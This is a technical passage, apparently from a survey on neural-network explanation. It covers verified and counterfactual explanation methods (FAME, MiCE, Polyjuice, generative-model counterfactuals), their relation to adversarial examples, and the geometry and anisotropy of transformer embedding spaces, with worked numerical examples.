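FAME frees many features at once, without ranking them. But changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as with x1 and x2 in the example network. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore compute a linear upper bound on how far each rival label's score could exceed the predicted label's. They then add the most that each freed feature could contribute to this difference. If the total is at or below zero for every rival, all these features can vary together.

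For the example network and a range of 0.8, one such bound on the lead of "no" is

−z ≤ 1.04 − 2·x1 − 0.2·x2 − 0.2·x3.

At (1, 1, 1) the bound equals −1.36. Freeing x2 and x3 adds at most 0.16 each and brings the bound to −1.04, so both can vary. Freeing only x1 adds 1.6 and brings the bound to 0.24, so this bound cannot certify x1, even though x1 can vary alone. FAME misses fewer such features because it recomputes the bounds for smaller regions and can use an exact verifier on the features that remain. Boumazouza and colleagues say they provide the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

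By 2026, researchers had applied verified explanations to these larger networks:

| Method | Network | What the explanation guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX with bounds only | Traffic signs, 106,416 ReLU units | Robust, but not necessarily minimal |
| FaVeX | Digits, about 230,000 ReLU units | Robust, with some features undecided |
| FAME | CIFAR-10, ResNet | Robust; minimal only relative to the bounds |
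| ViTaX | Digits, ResNet with 693,802 parameters | Protection against one chosen label |

The ViTaX result also needs qualifying because the method it used, CP-Star, may sometimes certify too many pixels. Wang and colleagues, who contrast CP-Star with deterministic solvers, used it to explain ten digits with this network in about a minute each. On a smaller network, CP-Star certified 130.3 pixels on average and the exact method 129.7, but a sound method cannot certify more than an exact one on the same images. None of the four networks in the table is a transformer, and BERT's embedding table alone has more than 30 times as many parameters as the ResNet that ViTaX explained.

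## Counterfactual texts and images

The counterexamples that VeriX stores prove that a label can change, but many of them look like noise. A counterfactual meant for people also has to be readable. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan and explains that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have been enough. Without knowing how the bank's algorithm works, the applicant can use this explanation to understand the decision, contest it if the bank has her income wrong, or decide what to change before she applies again.

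### The objective

Wachter and colleagues look for the counterfactual x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the network's output, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original input x. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from x. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

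Suppose the small example network has output z, the desired output y′ is 0, and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. Starting from (1, 1, 1), the best solution for λ = 1 lowers x1 to 0.125, where z is 0.25 and the label is still "yes". For λ = 10, it lowers x1 to 0.0125, where z is 0.025. As λ grows, the solution approaches the boundary without reaching it, so the desired output must be set slightly past the boundary to change the label. With y′ = −0.1 and λ = 10, z is −0.075 and the label is "no".

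The choice of distance decides which counterfactual counts as the nearest. Each of these three inputs lies on the boundary z = 0, where the label is already "no":

| New input | Inputs changed | Straight-line distance | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.238, 0.724, 0.724) | All three | 0.856 | 1.314 |
| (0, 1, 1) | x1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | x2 | 2 | 2 |

The first is the nearest point on the boundary by straight-line distance, but describing it takes three numbers. The second is farther away but much easier to state: "if x1 had been 0, the answer would have been no". It is also the nearest point when distance is the sum of absolute changes. Wachter and colleagues recommend this sum because minimizing it tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs. They also divide each feature's change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies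 in the data, so that the same change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot.

They use data about American law students to show what happens without such scaling. A small network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. It predicted a below-average result for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual that raised this prediction to the average had a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends near 4. After scaling by the standard deviation, the counterfactual had a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

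The first searches also produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which is coded as 0 or 1 in the data. Once Wachter and colleagues allowed only 0 and 1, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions for these students depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the outcome.

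Besides a new prediction, people usually want a counterfactual to be plausible, close to the original and different in only a few features, and they want a set of counterfactuals to be diverse. These goals can conflict. The third input in the table is the farthest from the original, but it may be the only useful one for somebody who cannot change x1. Wachter and colleagues get a diverse set by starting the search from different random points and keeping the different solutions it finds. Plausibility is harder to achieve because the objective doesn't include it. A simple limit can rule out a grade average of 8.4, but none can separate real photographs or sentences from nonsense.

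### MiCE

Minimising the objective over a text's embeddings would usually end at a point that corresponds to no words. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) therefore uses a second language model, the editor, to write the changes. MiCE explains why a classifier chose one label rather than a specific alternative. In one example, a reading-comprehension network was asked how a family would travel to a friend's house and chose "by train". The passage contained "meet you at the train station". When MiCE replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot" and, in the next sentence, "town" with "house", the answer changed to "on foot".

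The editor is a version of T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. Ross and colleagues first train it on the classifier's training texts. For each text, they compute the gradient of the label's score with respect to the embeddings, mask the 20 to 55 percent of tokens with the largest gradients, and put the label in front. The editor learns to restore the masked words from the remaining text and the label, and so learns which words go with which label.

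To explain a prediction, MiCE then searches for an edit:

1. Mask a share of the tokens, again those with the largest gradients, and put the desired label in front instead of the original one.
2. Let the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways and run the classifier on each result.
3. Use binary search over the masked share, between 0 and 55 percent, to find a small share that still changes the label.
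4. If no edit has worked, keep the three with the highest probability for the desired label and edit them again, for at most three rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers built on RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT. The desired label was always the second most probable one. They measured edit size as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original text. They measured fluency by comparing how well a language model predicts the edited and original texts, where 1 means no difference.

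| Task | Flip rate | Edit size | Fluency | Flip rate, random masks | Edit size, random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 | 100% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 | 96.8% | 37.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 | 79.9% | 44.0% |

The flip rates are high partly because the search continues until the label changes or the rounds run out. Edit size is more informative, and the edits are large. At 17.3 percent, an edit changes about 35 words of a 200-word review. MiCE cannot determine whether a smaller edit exists. The fluency scores also call for some caution, because Ross and colleagues computed them with the same T5 model from which they made the editor.

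Training the editor affected the size of its edits more than how often they changed the label. An untrained T5 changed the label of 99.5 percent of the reviews, but its edits covered 36 percent of the text. Putting the label in front of the text helped only when the editor saw it in both training and the search. When the editor saw it in only one of these stages, its edits still covered more than 32 percent of the text in reviews. One edit of a film review took about 15 seconds.

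### Polyjuice

In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) separate writing the edits from choosing among them. Their generator, also called Polyjuice, writes edits without using the classifier. It is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, such as "A dog is embraced by the woman" and "A dog is not embraced by the woman". A user can ask for one of eight kinds of change, including negation, a different quantity, an insertion or a deletion, and can mark where the change should occur. Polyjuice discards a result if GPT-2 assigns it a much lower probability than the original.

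Crowd workers judged that 76 to 86 percent of the sentences, depending on the task, were probably written by native speakers. The edited sentences stayed close to the originals, with an edit distance of 0.25, compared with 0.70 for ordinary GPT-2. RoBERTa, which replaced single words, stayed even closer (0.14), but its results were less varied.

To explain a classifier, Wu and colleagues run it on all of these sentences and show the edits whose effects differ most from what SHAP scores predict. For example, one classifier was 98.2 percent confident that two questions about helping a friend with depression were duplicates. Replacing "friend" with "woman" changed the label, even though "friend" had a low score. Replacing "in depression" with "suicidal" did not change the label, although the replaced words had high scores.

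A study of thirteen graduate students with experience of model explanations tested whether such examples add anything. The students saw a question pair, the prediction and the SHAP scores, and wrote about six edits to see how the prediction changed. They then guessed the classifier's predictions for new edits. On the surprising Polyjuice edits they were wrong 45 percent of the time, only slightly better than random guessing. The error rate was high partly because these edits were selected to contradict the scores the students had just seen. The students could also have learned from their own edits, but 84 percent of those changed words with high scores, so they learned little about the rest of the sentence.

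Polyjuice can also uncover patterns across many texts. Wu and colleagues studied a classifier that predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They negated the second sentence in 895 pairs that the classifier had correctly labelled neutral. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the prediction to "contradiction" in about 43 percent of cases, while replacing the first word with "no", as in "No woman is looking out the window", did so in 92.8 percent. The classifier had apparently learned to associate "no" with contradiction, whatever the first sentence was about.

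### Large language models as editors

Polyjuice needs pairs of sentences for training, and *TIGTEC* (2023) argues that such pairs do not exist for every classification problem. A large language model can generate counterfactuals without them. Its prompt contains the text, the current label, the desired label and a request for a small edit. A program then runs the classifier on each proposed text and, among those that receive the desired label, keeps the one closest to the original. In free text, nobody can say how close this is to the smallest possible edit, because finding that edit would mean searching through every text.

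In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using inputs so simple that they can try all of them. They also study a more demanding task, in which the language model explains its own prediction. For example, the model predicts from a description of a house that the house costs less than $1.5 million, and then has to say how the house would need to differ to change that prediction.

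The three tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from age and education, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and whether a patient has heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. Mayne and colleagues put every one of them to each model, which gave them its complete decision boundary and the true nearest counterfactual for every input. They then checked each counterfactual the model had written in two ways. It is valid if the model changes its prediction when it sees the new input in a separate conversation. Its excess distance is

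d(original, model's counterfactual) − d(original, nearest counterfactual),

where d averages the changes over the features, each as a share of its range. Suppose a house has two bedrooms, two bathrooms, two floors and 2,000 square feet, and raising the area to 4,000 would be enough to change the prediction. The distance to the nearest counterfactual is then at most 0.05. A model that proposes the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, has moved 0.73.

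When the instructions only asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid one, but its excess distances were 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. To make a house expensive, it proposed the largest house in the data 46 percent of the time. That answer is correct but uninformative, like telling a rejected loan applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of a million pounds. On average, the seven models found the nearest counterfactual in only 2.9 percent of cases.

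When told to make the smallest possible change, the models made changes too small. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent. For o3 it fell to around 40 percent, although its valid counterfactuals were now almost minimal, with excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02. The seven models found the nearest counterfactual in 14.9 percent of cases on average, and none did so in more than 32 percent on any task.

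Mayne and colleagues tested several possible causes of the models' poor counterfactuals. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, twenty rewordings of the prompts and three other measures of distance made little difference. The model's decision boundary was also stable enough to target, since 91.4 percent of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. Some models could not compare distances reliably, but o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials. The models seem to lack knowledge of their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer and often reasoned about the boundary of some outside model. Telling it to predict its own answer step by step raised the validity of its counterfactuals only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

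The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. But among these seven, the generally stronger models were not clearly better at this task, and longer reasoning did not help. Invalid answers are easy to catch by giving the model the edited input in a new conversation, and without this check a counterfactual is only an unverified prediction of the model's own behavior.

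### Why changing pixels directly produces noise

Images are continuous inputs, so one can follow the classifier's gradient until the label changes. This usually takes only tiny steps, and the result is an adversarial example that looks just like the original. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, explain this by assuming that real images lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel grids. Changing the hair colour of a person in a photograph, or turning her head, moves the image along this surface. Almost all other directions lead off the surface, towards noise. The classifier was not trained on anything there, so its response in those directions is more or less arbitrary and often strong.

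Their remedy is to search in the coordinates of a generative model, a network g that turns a vector z of random numbers into a realistic image. The search starts from the vector that produces the original image, and each step is

z_new = z + λ · ∂f_t(g(z)) / ∂z,

where f_t is the probability of the target label t. It stops when f_t passes a threshold, normally 0.99, and returns g(z). To see what this does to the image, let J be the Jacobian of the generator. For a small step, the image changes by

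λ · J Jᵀ · ∇f_t,

so the matrix J Jᵀ reshapes the classifier's gradient before the image moves. Suppose images have only two pixels and real ones lie close to the horizontal axis. A generator that fits them might be g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.1·z₂). If the classifier's gradient is (0.2, 3), a step along it goes almost straight up, away from the real images. The step through the generator is proportional to (0.2, 0.03), which runs nearly parallel to the axis.

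Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the thickness of the layer of real images around the surface approaches zero, the generator suppresses movement off the surface completely. The proof is most direct for normalizing flows, which are generators that can be inverted exactly, so every image has exactly one vector z. The method is named after diffeomorphisms, smooth mappings with a smooth inverse. Flows need a lot of memory for large images. Autoencoders, which compress an image and restore it, and GANs, which learn to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, need less memory. However, the proof for them requires stronger assumptions, and they reproduce the original image only approximately.

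One test used points on a spiral in three dimensions, where the true surface is known. After 1,000 searches, the median distance from that surface was 2.34 for the ordinary gradient and 0.01 for the search through a flow. With images, searching through a flow made the changes recognisable. Handwritten fours turned into nines when the gap at the top closed, while the slant and thickness of the strokes stayed the same. Faces became blond with little change outside the hair. In chest X-rays, the region around the heart grew brighter, so the heart looked enlarged.

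To measure realism, Dombrowski and colleagues trained simpler classifiers on the same data and applied them to the counterfactuals and the adversarial examples. These classifiers assigned the target label to the counterfactuals much more often. The ten real images most similar to a counterfactual also belonged to the target class more often than the ten most similar to an adversarial example. A third measure, IM1, uses two autoencoders, one trained on images of the target class and the other on images of the original class. It is the first autoencoder's error on the new image divided by the second's, so a low value means that the image fits the target class better. The counterfactuals scored lower than the adversarial examples on both digits and faces.

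They also compared their method with three earlier ones on the faces, using the same generator and classifier and a threshold of 0.5. A method by Joshi and colleagues penalises departures from the original image. Its results were more similar to the originals, but the independent classifier assigned fewer of them to the target class. A method by Zhao and colleagues tries random changes to z instead of following the gradient. It took a median of 15 minutes per image and succeeded in 438 of 500 cases, but it was at a disadvantage because it was designed for generators with far fewer coordinates than a flow. Van Looveren and Klaise's method pulls the image towards typical examples of the target class. The independent classifier assigned its results to that class, but they lost many details of the original faces.

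A good counterfactual image can show whether a classifier uses an object's shape or its size, which a map of important pixels cannot. Dombrowski and colleagues imagine a classifier that must distinguish circles from squares in data where every circle is twice as large as the squares. A pixel map would highlight the objects whether the classifier had learned shape or size. If the classifier had learned size, a counterfactual would show a larger square or a smaller circle.

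### Diffusion models

Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, recommend generative models for complex problems where other methods fail or need too much computation. Diffusion models are a more recent type that produces very realistic images. They learn to remove random noise from a picture a little at a time. A typical method for counterfactuals adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph and then removes it in many steps. At each step it makes three changes to the noisy image x:

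x_new = D(x) + s · ∇ log f_t(x̂) − r · ∇ d(x̂, x₀).

D(x) is the image with slightly less noise, x̂ is the model's current estimate of the final image, and x₀ is the original photograph. The second term pushes the image towards the target label with strength s, and the third keeps it near the original with strength r. The classifier must take x̂ as input, because a noisy image would be off-distribution for it.

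The amount of noise added at the start limits how much can change. A little noise erases only fine texture, so the method can recolour hair but not replace a square with a circle. With more noise it can change shapes, but the restoration can also change the background and the person's identity, which may have nothing to do with the label. GANs have a similar problem. Dombrowski and colleagues found that their GAN failed to reproduce an arm in one photograph even before the search began, so they compared the counterfactual with the GAN's version of the original instead of the photograph.

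### Are counterfactuals adversarial examples?

An adversarial perturbation is usually defined as the smallest change that alters an image's label, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". The example network supports this, since the point (0.238, 0.724, 0.724) is the solution to both problems and the calculation is the same whether the purpose is to explain the network or to fool it. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be when they are not.

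Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ formally in how the new input relates to its true label and in how strictly it must stay close to the original. The first difference is clearer. The model always misclassifies an adversarial example, but it need not misclassify a counterfactual. When an image of a four is changed into a nine, the correct label changes along with the prediction. For the loan applicant, there may be no correct label, only the bank's decision.

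Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and argue that the difference lies in their meaning. "If your income had been £45,000" explains something because income is a concept people use, while "if these 3,000 pixels had been slightly brighter" has the same form but explains nothing. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

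These positions conflict less than they seem to. Freiesleben's distinction depends on the true label, which is absent from the objective of Wachter and colleagues, so minimising that objective can return either a counterfactual or an adversarial example. In practice, both can even lie on the same search path. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), on teaching models to give plausible explanations, calls counterfactuals "nascent" if the search has not yet converged and labels them AE, the usual abbreviation for adversarial example. It calls them "mature" once they pass a probability threshold or the search has used all its steps.

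An adversarial example can also help explain a classifier. Wu and colleagues give the sentence pair "A woman is holding a baby by a window" and "This woman is looking out the window". Their classifier correctly classified the pair as neutral, meaning that neither sentence follows from or contradicts the other. Its answer stayed the same when the second sentence said "is not looking" but changed to "contradiction" for "isn't looking". The two wordings mean the same thing, so replacing "is not" with "isn't" gives an adversarial example. The change is also easy to understand, and it shows that a contraction can affect the classifier's answer. Whether an example is adversarial depends on the correct label, which is separate from its usefulness as an explanation, since that depends on whether a person can understand the change.

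### Whose knowledge does the edit show?

The second model that keeps counterfactuals realistic also determines what they look like. If T5 uses what it has learned about negative film reviews to rewrite a positive one, any competent classifier will change its label, including one that relies only on the word "masterpiece". The edit may therefore reflect the differences between positive and negative reviews more than the behaviour of this classifier. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) raises this doubt about Polyjuice, because the classifier only filters the sentences after they have been generated.

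One answer is that the filter is enough, because the change in prediction is a fact about the classifier, whoever wrote the new text. It shows that the whole edit is sufficient to change the prediction, but not which part of the edit mattered. Suppose an editor changes the input of the example network from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0). The label becomes "no", but the changes to x2 and x3 were unnecessary, since (0, 1, 1) is also "no". An edit of 35 words may contain many unnecessary changes. We can look for them by undoing the changes one at a time and running the classifier again, as long as the partly restored sentences still make sense.

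A further defence of MiCE is that the classifier's gradient determines which words the editor may change. Choosing the words at random instead increased the size of the edits on film reviews from 17.3 to 25.7 percent, so the gradient contributes information about the classifier. But the untrained editor, which also used the gradient, needed edits of 36 percent, so the editor's knowledge of the labels matters at least as much. When Ross and colleagues trained editors on human labels instead of the classifier's predictions, the edits were almost the same size (18.5 percent). This doesn't show which source of knowledge the edits depended on, because the classifier agreed with the human labels on about 96 percent of test reviews.

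The classifier's mistakes are the best evidence against the objection. An editor that reflected only general patterns of English would not be expected to treat "isn't" and "is not" differently, and those patterns don't explain the classifier's excessive sensitivity to the word "no". If a sensible edit leads to a senseless prediction, the classifier must be at fault. An edit that leads to the expected prediction is much less informative, because a classifier that relies on a lucky shortcut may respond the same way as a good one.

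Realism tests have the same problem. Dombrowski and colleagues count it in a counterfactual's favour if independent classifiers also accept the new label. This is a good way to exclude noise, but a counterfactual that exposed one classifier's reliance on, say, background colour would fail the test because the other classifiers don't share that reliance. A method with a perfect score may therefore have shown only what blond hair looks like, and nothing specific to the classifier it was meant to explain.

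Changes that the editor never proposes also go untested. Wu and colleagues warn that Polyjuice favours some kinds of change over others and, in some contexts, words with negative sentiment over positive ones. For images, *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) shows that two generators can reproduce exactly the same collection of images and still edit a picture differently when changing one feature. If most grey-haired people in the photographs are old, one generator may add wrinkles when it turns the hair grey, while another leaves the face alone. The result concerns edits meant to respect cause and effect, but the same ambiguity affects explanations. An age classifier would respond differently to the two pictures, and a user who saw only the one with wrinkles could not tell whether the classifier had reacted to the hair or the wrinkles. Running the search with two generators would at least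 reveal such a disagreement. The same precaution makes sense for the decoders that Benfenati and colleagues use to turn changed embeddings back into text.

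## The shape of embedding spaces

Several of the methods above move embeddings through a space in which only isolated points are real tokens. The meaning of such a move depends on how close a word's neighbours are, whether they surround it evenly, and whether the space between tokens has any regular structure.

### Measuring anisotropy

The usual measure of crowding is cosine similarity, a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) defines an isotropic space as one in which the embeddings are not concentrated in any direction, so that randomly chosen words have a cosine near zero. An average well above zero indicates anisotropy.

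Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with the two-dimensional embeddings A = (4, 1), B = (4, −1), C = (5, 0) and D = (3, 0). The average cosine over the six pairs is 0.96. The mean of the four embeddings is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in four different directions and have an average cosine of −0.33. A general formula explains this number. If û₁, …, û_N are the embeddings scaled to length 1, then

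average cosine = (‖û₁ + … + û_N‖² − N) / (N(N − 1)).

When the scaled vectors cancel out, the average is −1/(N − 1), which is practically zero for a vocabulary of 30,000.

Subtracting the mean does not change any distance, so A and B are still 2 apart. A high average cosine may therefore mean only that the cloud of tokens lies far from the origin compared with its width.

A low average can also mislead. The points (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have an average cosine of −0.33 as well, although the cloud is ten times as wide as it is high. To detect this, one can compare the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along the cloud's main axes. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) examines one such measure, IsoScore*, and shows that it depends only on the sum of the variances and the sum of their squares. Leaving aside an adjustment to the estimated variances, the score is

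((Σλ)² / Σλ² − 1) / (d − 1).

IsoScore* is 1 if all variances are equal and 0 if the points vary along a single line. The wide cloud scores 0.02, and so would the same cloud turned upright. The 2026 paper points out this limitation, that IsoScore* measures how much anisotropy there is but not which directions carry it. Moving an embedding along or across the crowded directions therefore requires looking at the axes themselves.

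### How training produces a cone

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019), Gao, He and colleagues trained a transformer to translate English into German and projected its word embeddings onto a plane. The embeddings lay in a narrow cone, and almost every pair had a positive cosine similarity. Embeddings from word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, spread out in all directions around the origin.

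The translation model uses its embedding table twice, to represent input words and to score candidates for the next word. If h is the hidden state after the text so far, word l gets the score h · w_l, where w_l is its embedding. Each training step raises the probability of the correct word. For every other word, the part of the step that comes from this scoring is

Δw_l = −η · p_l · h,

where η is the step size and p_l the probability the model gave to word l. Even "is" makes up only about 1 percent of the words in the training text, so almost every word is a wrong answer almost all the time, and training keeps pushing its embedding away from the current hidden state. If the hidden states have a direction in common, these pushes add up.

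Gao and colleagues first analyse a word that never occurs. Suppose the only hidden states are (2, 1) and (2, −1). The embedding (−1, 0) gives the word a score of −2 in both cases, and (−10, 0) gives it −20. Moving the embedding further left always lowers the score, so the best position is infinitely far away. They prove that some direction gives negative scores for all hidden states exactly when the origin lies outside their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. They also show that layer normalisation, which standardises each hidden state and then applies a trained scale and offset, makes this almost certain in practice. Rare words behave much like absent ones, because their few occurrences barely shift the best position.

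Biś and colleagues (2021) also attribute the crowding to a drift that the embeddings share during training. This drift moves all the embeddings together without changing the distances between them, as in the four-token example, so subtracting the mean removes it. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) gives evidence that the crowding starts with rare tokens, since freezing only their embeddings during training reduced it across the entire vocabulary.

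It is less clear whether the cone does harm. Gao and colleagues added the average cosine to the training objective as a penalty. BLEU scores (which measure overlap with human translations) rose from 27.30 to 28.38 for English to German and from 31.00 to 31.93 for German to English. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, prove that embeddings can still degenerate under certain conditions despite this penalty. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (2022) tested the leading methods for making transformer embeddings more isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. For BERT-like models, *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that increasing isotropy alone can make embeddings worse, because it doesn't ensure that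 words with related meanings lie together. It also found that BART, a pretrained model with an encoder and a decoder, kept the shape of its embeddings during fine-tuning, whereas training from scratch on a task produced a cone.

### Clusters within the cone

A space can be anisotropic as a whole but isotropic locally. Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, were puzzled that language models succeed even though most of their contextual embeddings are very similar. They found that the embeddings form isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds, and argue that isotropy exists within this local structure. A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, so a rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even though it occupies three-dimensional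 space.

*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) checked this by dividing contextual embeddings into clusters with k-means and subtracting each cluster's mean. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The paper suggests that the choice of measure may explain the conflict, since Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity. This could happen because, as with the long, thin cloud above, subtracting the mean brings the average cosine of any reasonably symmetrical cluster close to zero, however stretched the cluster is. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence of local isotropy, and the finding of local isotropy is more secure for BERT and RoBERTa than for GPT-2.

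All of these results describe samples. Contextual embeddings depend on the text, so a different collection of texts produces a different cloud of points. Many studies also compute the average cosine similarity from a small number of random pairs.

### Coordinates that dominate the cosine

A few coordinates can cause much of the anisotropy in contextual embeddings. Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Catch the "Tails" of BERT*, found that the 557th coordinate is the smallest in nearly all of BERT's contextual vectors. In RoBERTa, the 588th is always the largest and the 77th the smallest. They identified these coordinates as the major cause of anisotropy in both models. After they removed these coordinates, a word's vectors in different sentences became more similar.

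A single constant coordinate can make otherwise unrelated vectors look similar. Suppose 767 of a vector's 768 coordinates vary independently around zero with variance 1, and the remaining coordinate is always −20. The average dot product of two such vectors is 400 and their average squared length is 1,167, so their cosine is about 0.34. Without the constant coordinate, it would be about zero. A coordinate that is the same for every token would therefore influence a cosine search for the nearest token. The network may still need that coordinate for its computations, but we can't tell from similarity measurements whether it does.

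### Whether transformers are always anisotropic

Rare words cannot be the whole explanation for anisotropy, because *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) also found it in character-based language models, which have small vocabularies, and in transformers trained on other kinds of data. The degree of anisotropy did not always follow the drift of the representations. The paper analyzed the attention mechanism only in untrained layers, so that analysis could not show what happens during training.

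The later version, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), tracked queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine how much one position attends to another. During training, these vectors drifted along a shared direction, which made their dot products larger in absolute value and allowed sharper attention. For example, dot products of 1 and 2 give two positions attention weights of 0.27 and 0.73, while dot products of 10 and 20 give the second position almost all the attention. Softmax depends only on the differences between dot products, so the drift can sharpen attention only if it also widens those differences.

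The paper concludes that anisotropy affects almost all transformers and suggests that a different form of attention might reduce it. This explanation concerns hidden states, whereas Gao and colleagues explain the crowding of the embedding table. A method that changes input embeddings is subject to both effects, because it starts from the table and the network then turns each changed embedding into hidden states.

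### Do tokens lie on a smooth surface?

Many methods for analysing embeddings assume that the tokens lie on or near a smooth manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, test this assumption by counting neighbours. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of evenly spread points within it. On a plane it quadruples the number, and in general the number grows as

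count ≈ c · r^dimension.

If we plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius, the slope is the local dimension. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53.

On a manifold, the slope should stay the same as the radius grows, up to a limit that depends on how sharply the manifold bends. Robinson and colleagues also test a more permissive structure, a fibre bundle, which can have one dimension at small distances and a lower one at larger distances. In a long rope, for example, the number of points grows with the cube of the radius within the rope's thickness, and in proportion to the radius beyond that. A significant change in slope is therefore evidence against a manifold, and a significant increase is also evidence against a fibre bundle. The slope would increase at a point on a thin thread close to a solid block, because the point has few neighbours until the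 radius reaches the block.

The tests covered the embedding tables of four open language models:

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Tokens that fail the fibre bundle test (smaller / larger radius) | Median dimension (smaller / larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
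| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four vocabularies forms a manifold, partly because the local dimension varies widely from token to token, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Their estimates are rough. Llemma's median of 4,096 equals the full number of coordinates, and at that slope, increasing the radius by 0.1 percent takes in about 60 times as many tokens. Llemma has 32,016 tokens, so growth that fast can continue only over a tiny range of distances.

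Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test, though the paper describes the rejections as frequent. A single failure is enough to refute the claim that the vocabulary is smooth everywhere. The test is uninformative for the other tokens, since passing it doesn't prove that the neighbourhood is smooth. A failure means either a true irregularity, such as a sharp tip, or very strong curvature, because a smooth surface that bends sharply enough can pass through any finite set of points. Robinson and colleagues estimated the permitted curvature by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

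Most tokens that fail are word fragments or occur only at the start of a word. Some that fail the fibre bundle test, such as "affect", "monitor" and "wins", have several meanings or grammatical roles. Llemma and Mistral have identical tokens but different irregularities, so the irregularities must depend on training as well as on language.

Robinson and colleagues also prove that irregularities carry over into the output of generic transformers if the output is long enough and the context is at least as long as the output. "Generic" means almost all possible transformers, so a trained one could be an exception. The output must have more than 2wd/ℓ tokens, where w is the length of the context, d is the dimension of a manifold that contains the tokens and ℓ is the number of coordinates. For Mistral, with d = 48 and w = ℓ = 4,096, the output must have at least 97 tokens. With the dimensions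 measured at smaller radii, Mistral and Pythia meet the conditions but GPT-2 and Llemma do not. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but leave the experiments to future work.

Their result is compatible with the mathematics that Benfenati and colleagues use to explore equivalence classes. That theory treats every point of the embedding space as a possible input, and the full space is smooth whether or not the tokens lie on a smooth surface within it. However, it is difficult to interpret the path as a gradual change from one word to another.

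### Class directions in vision transformers

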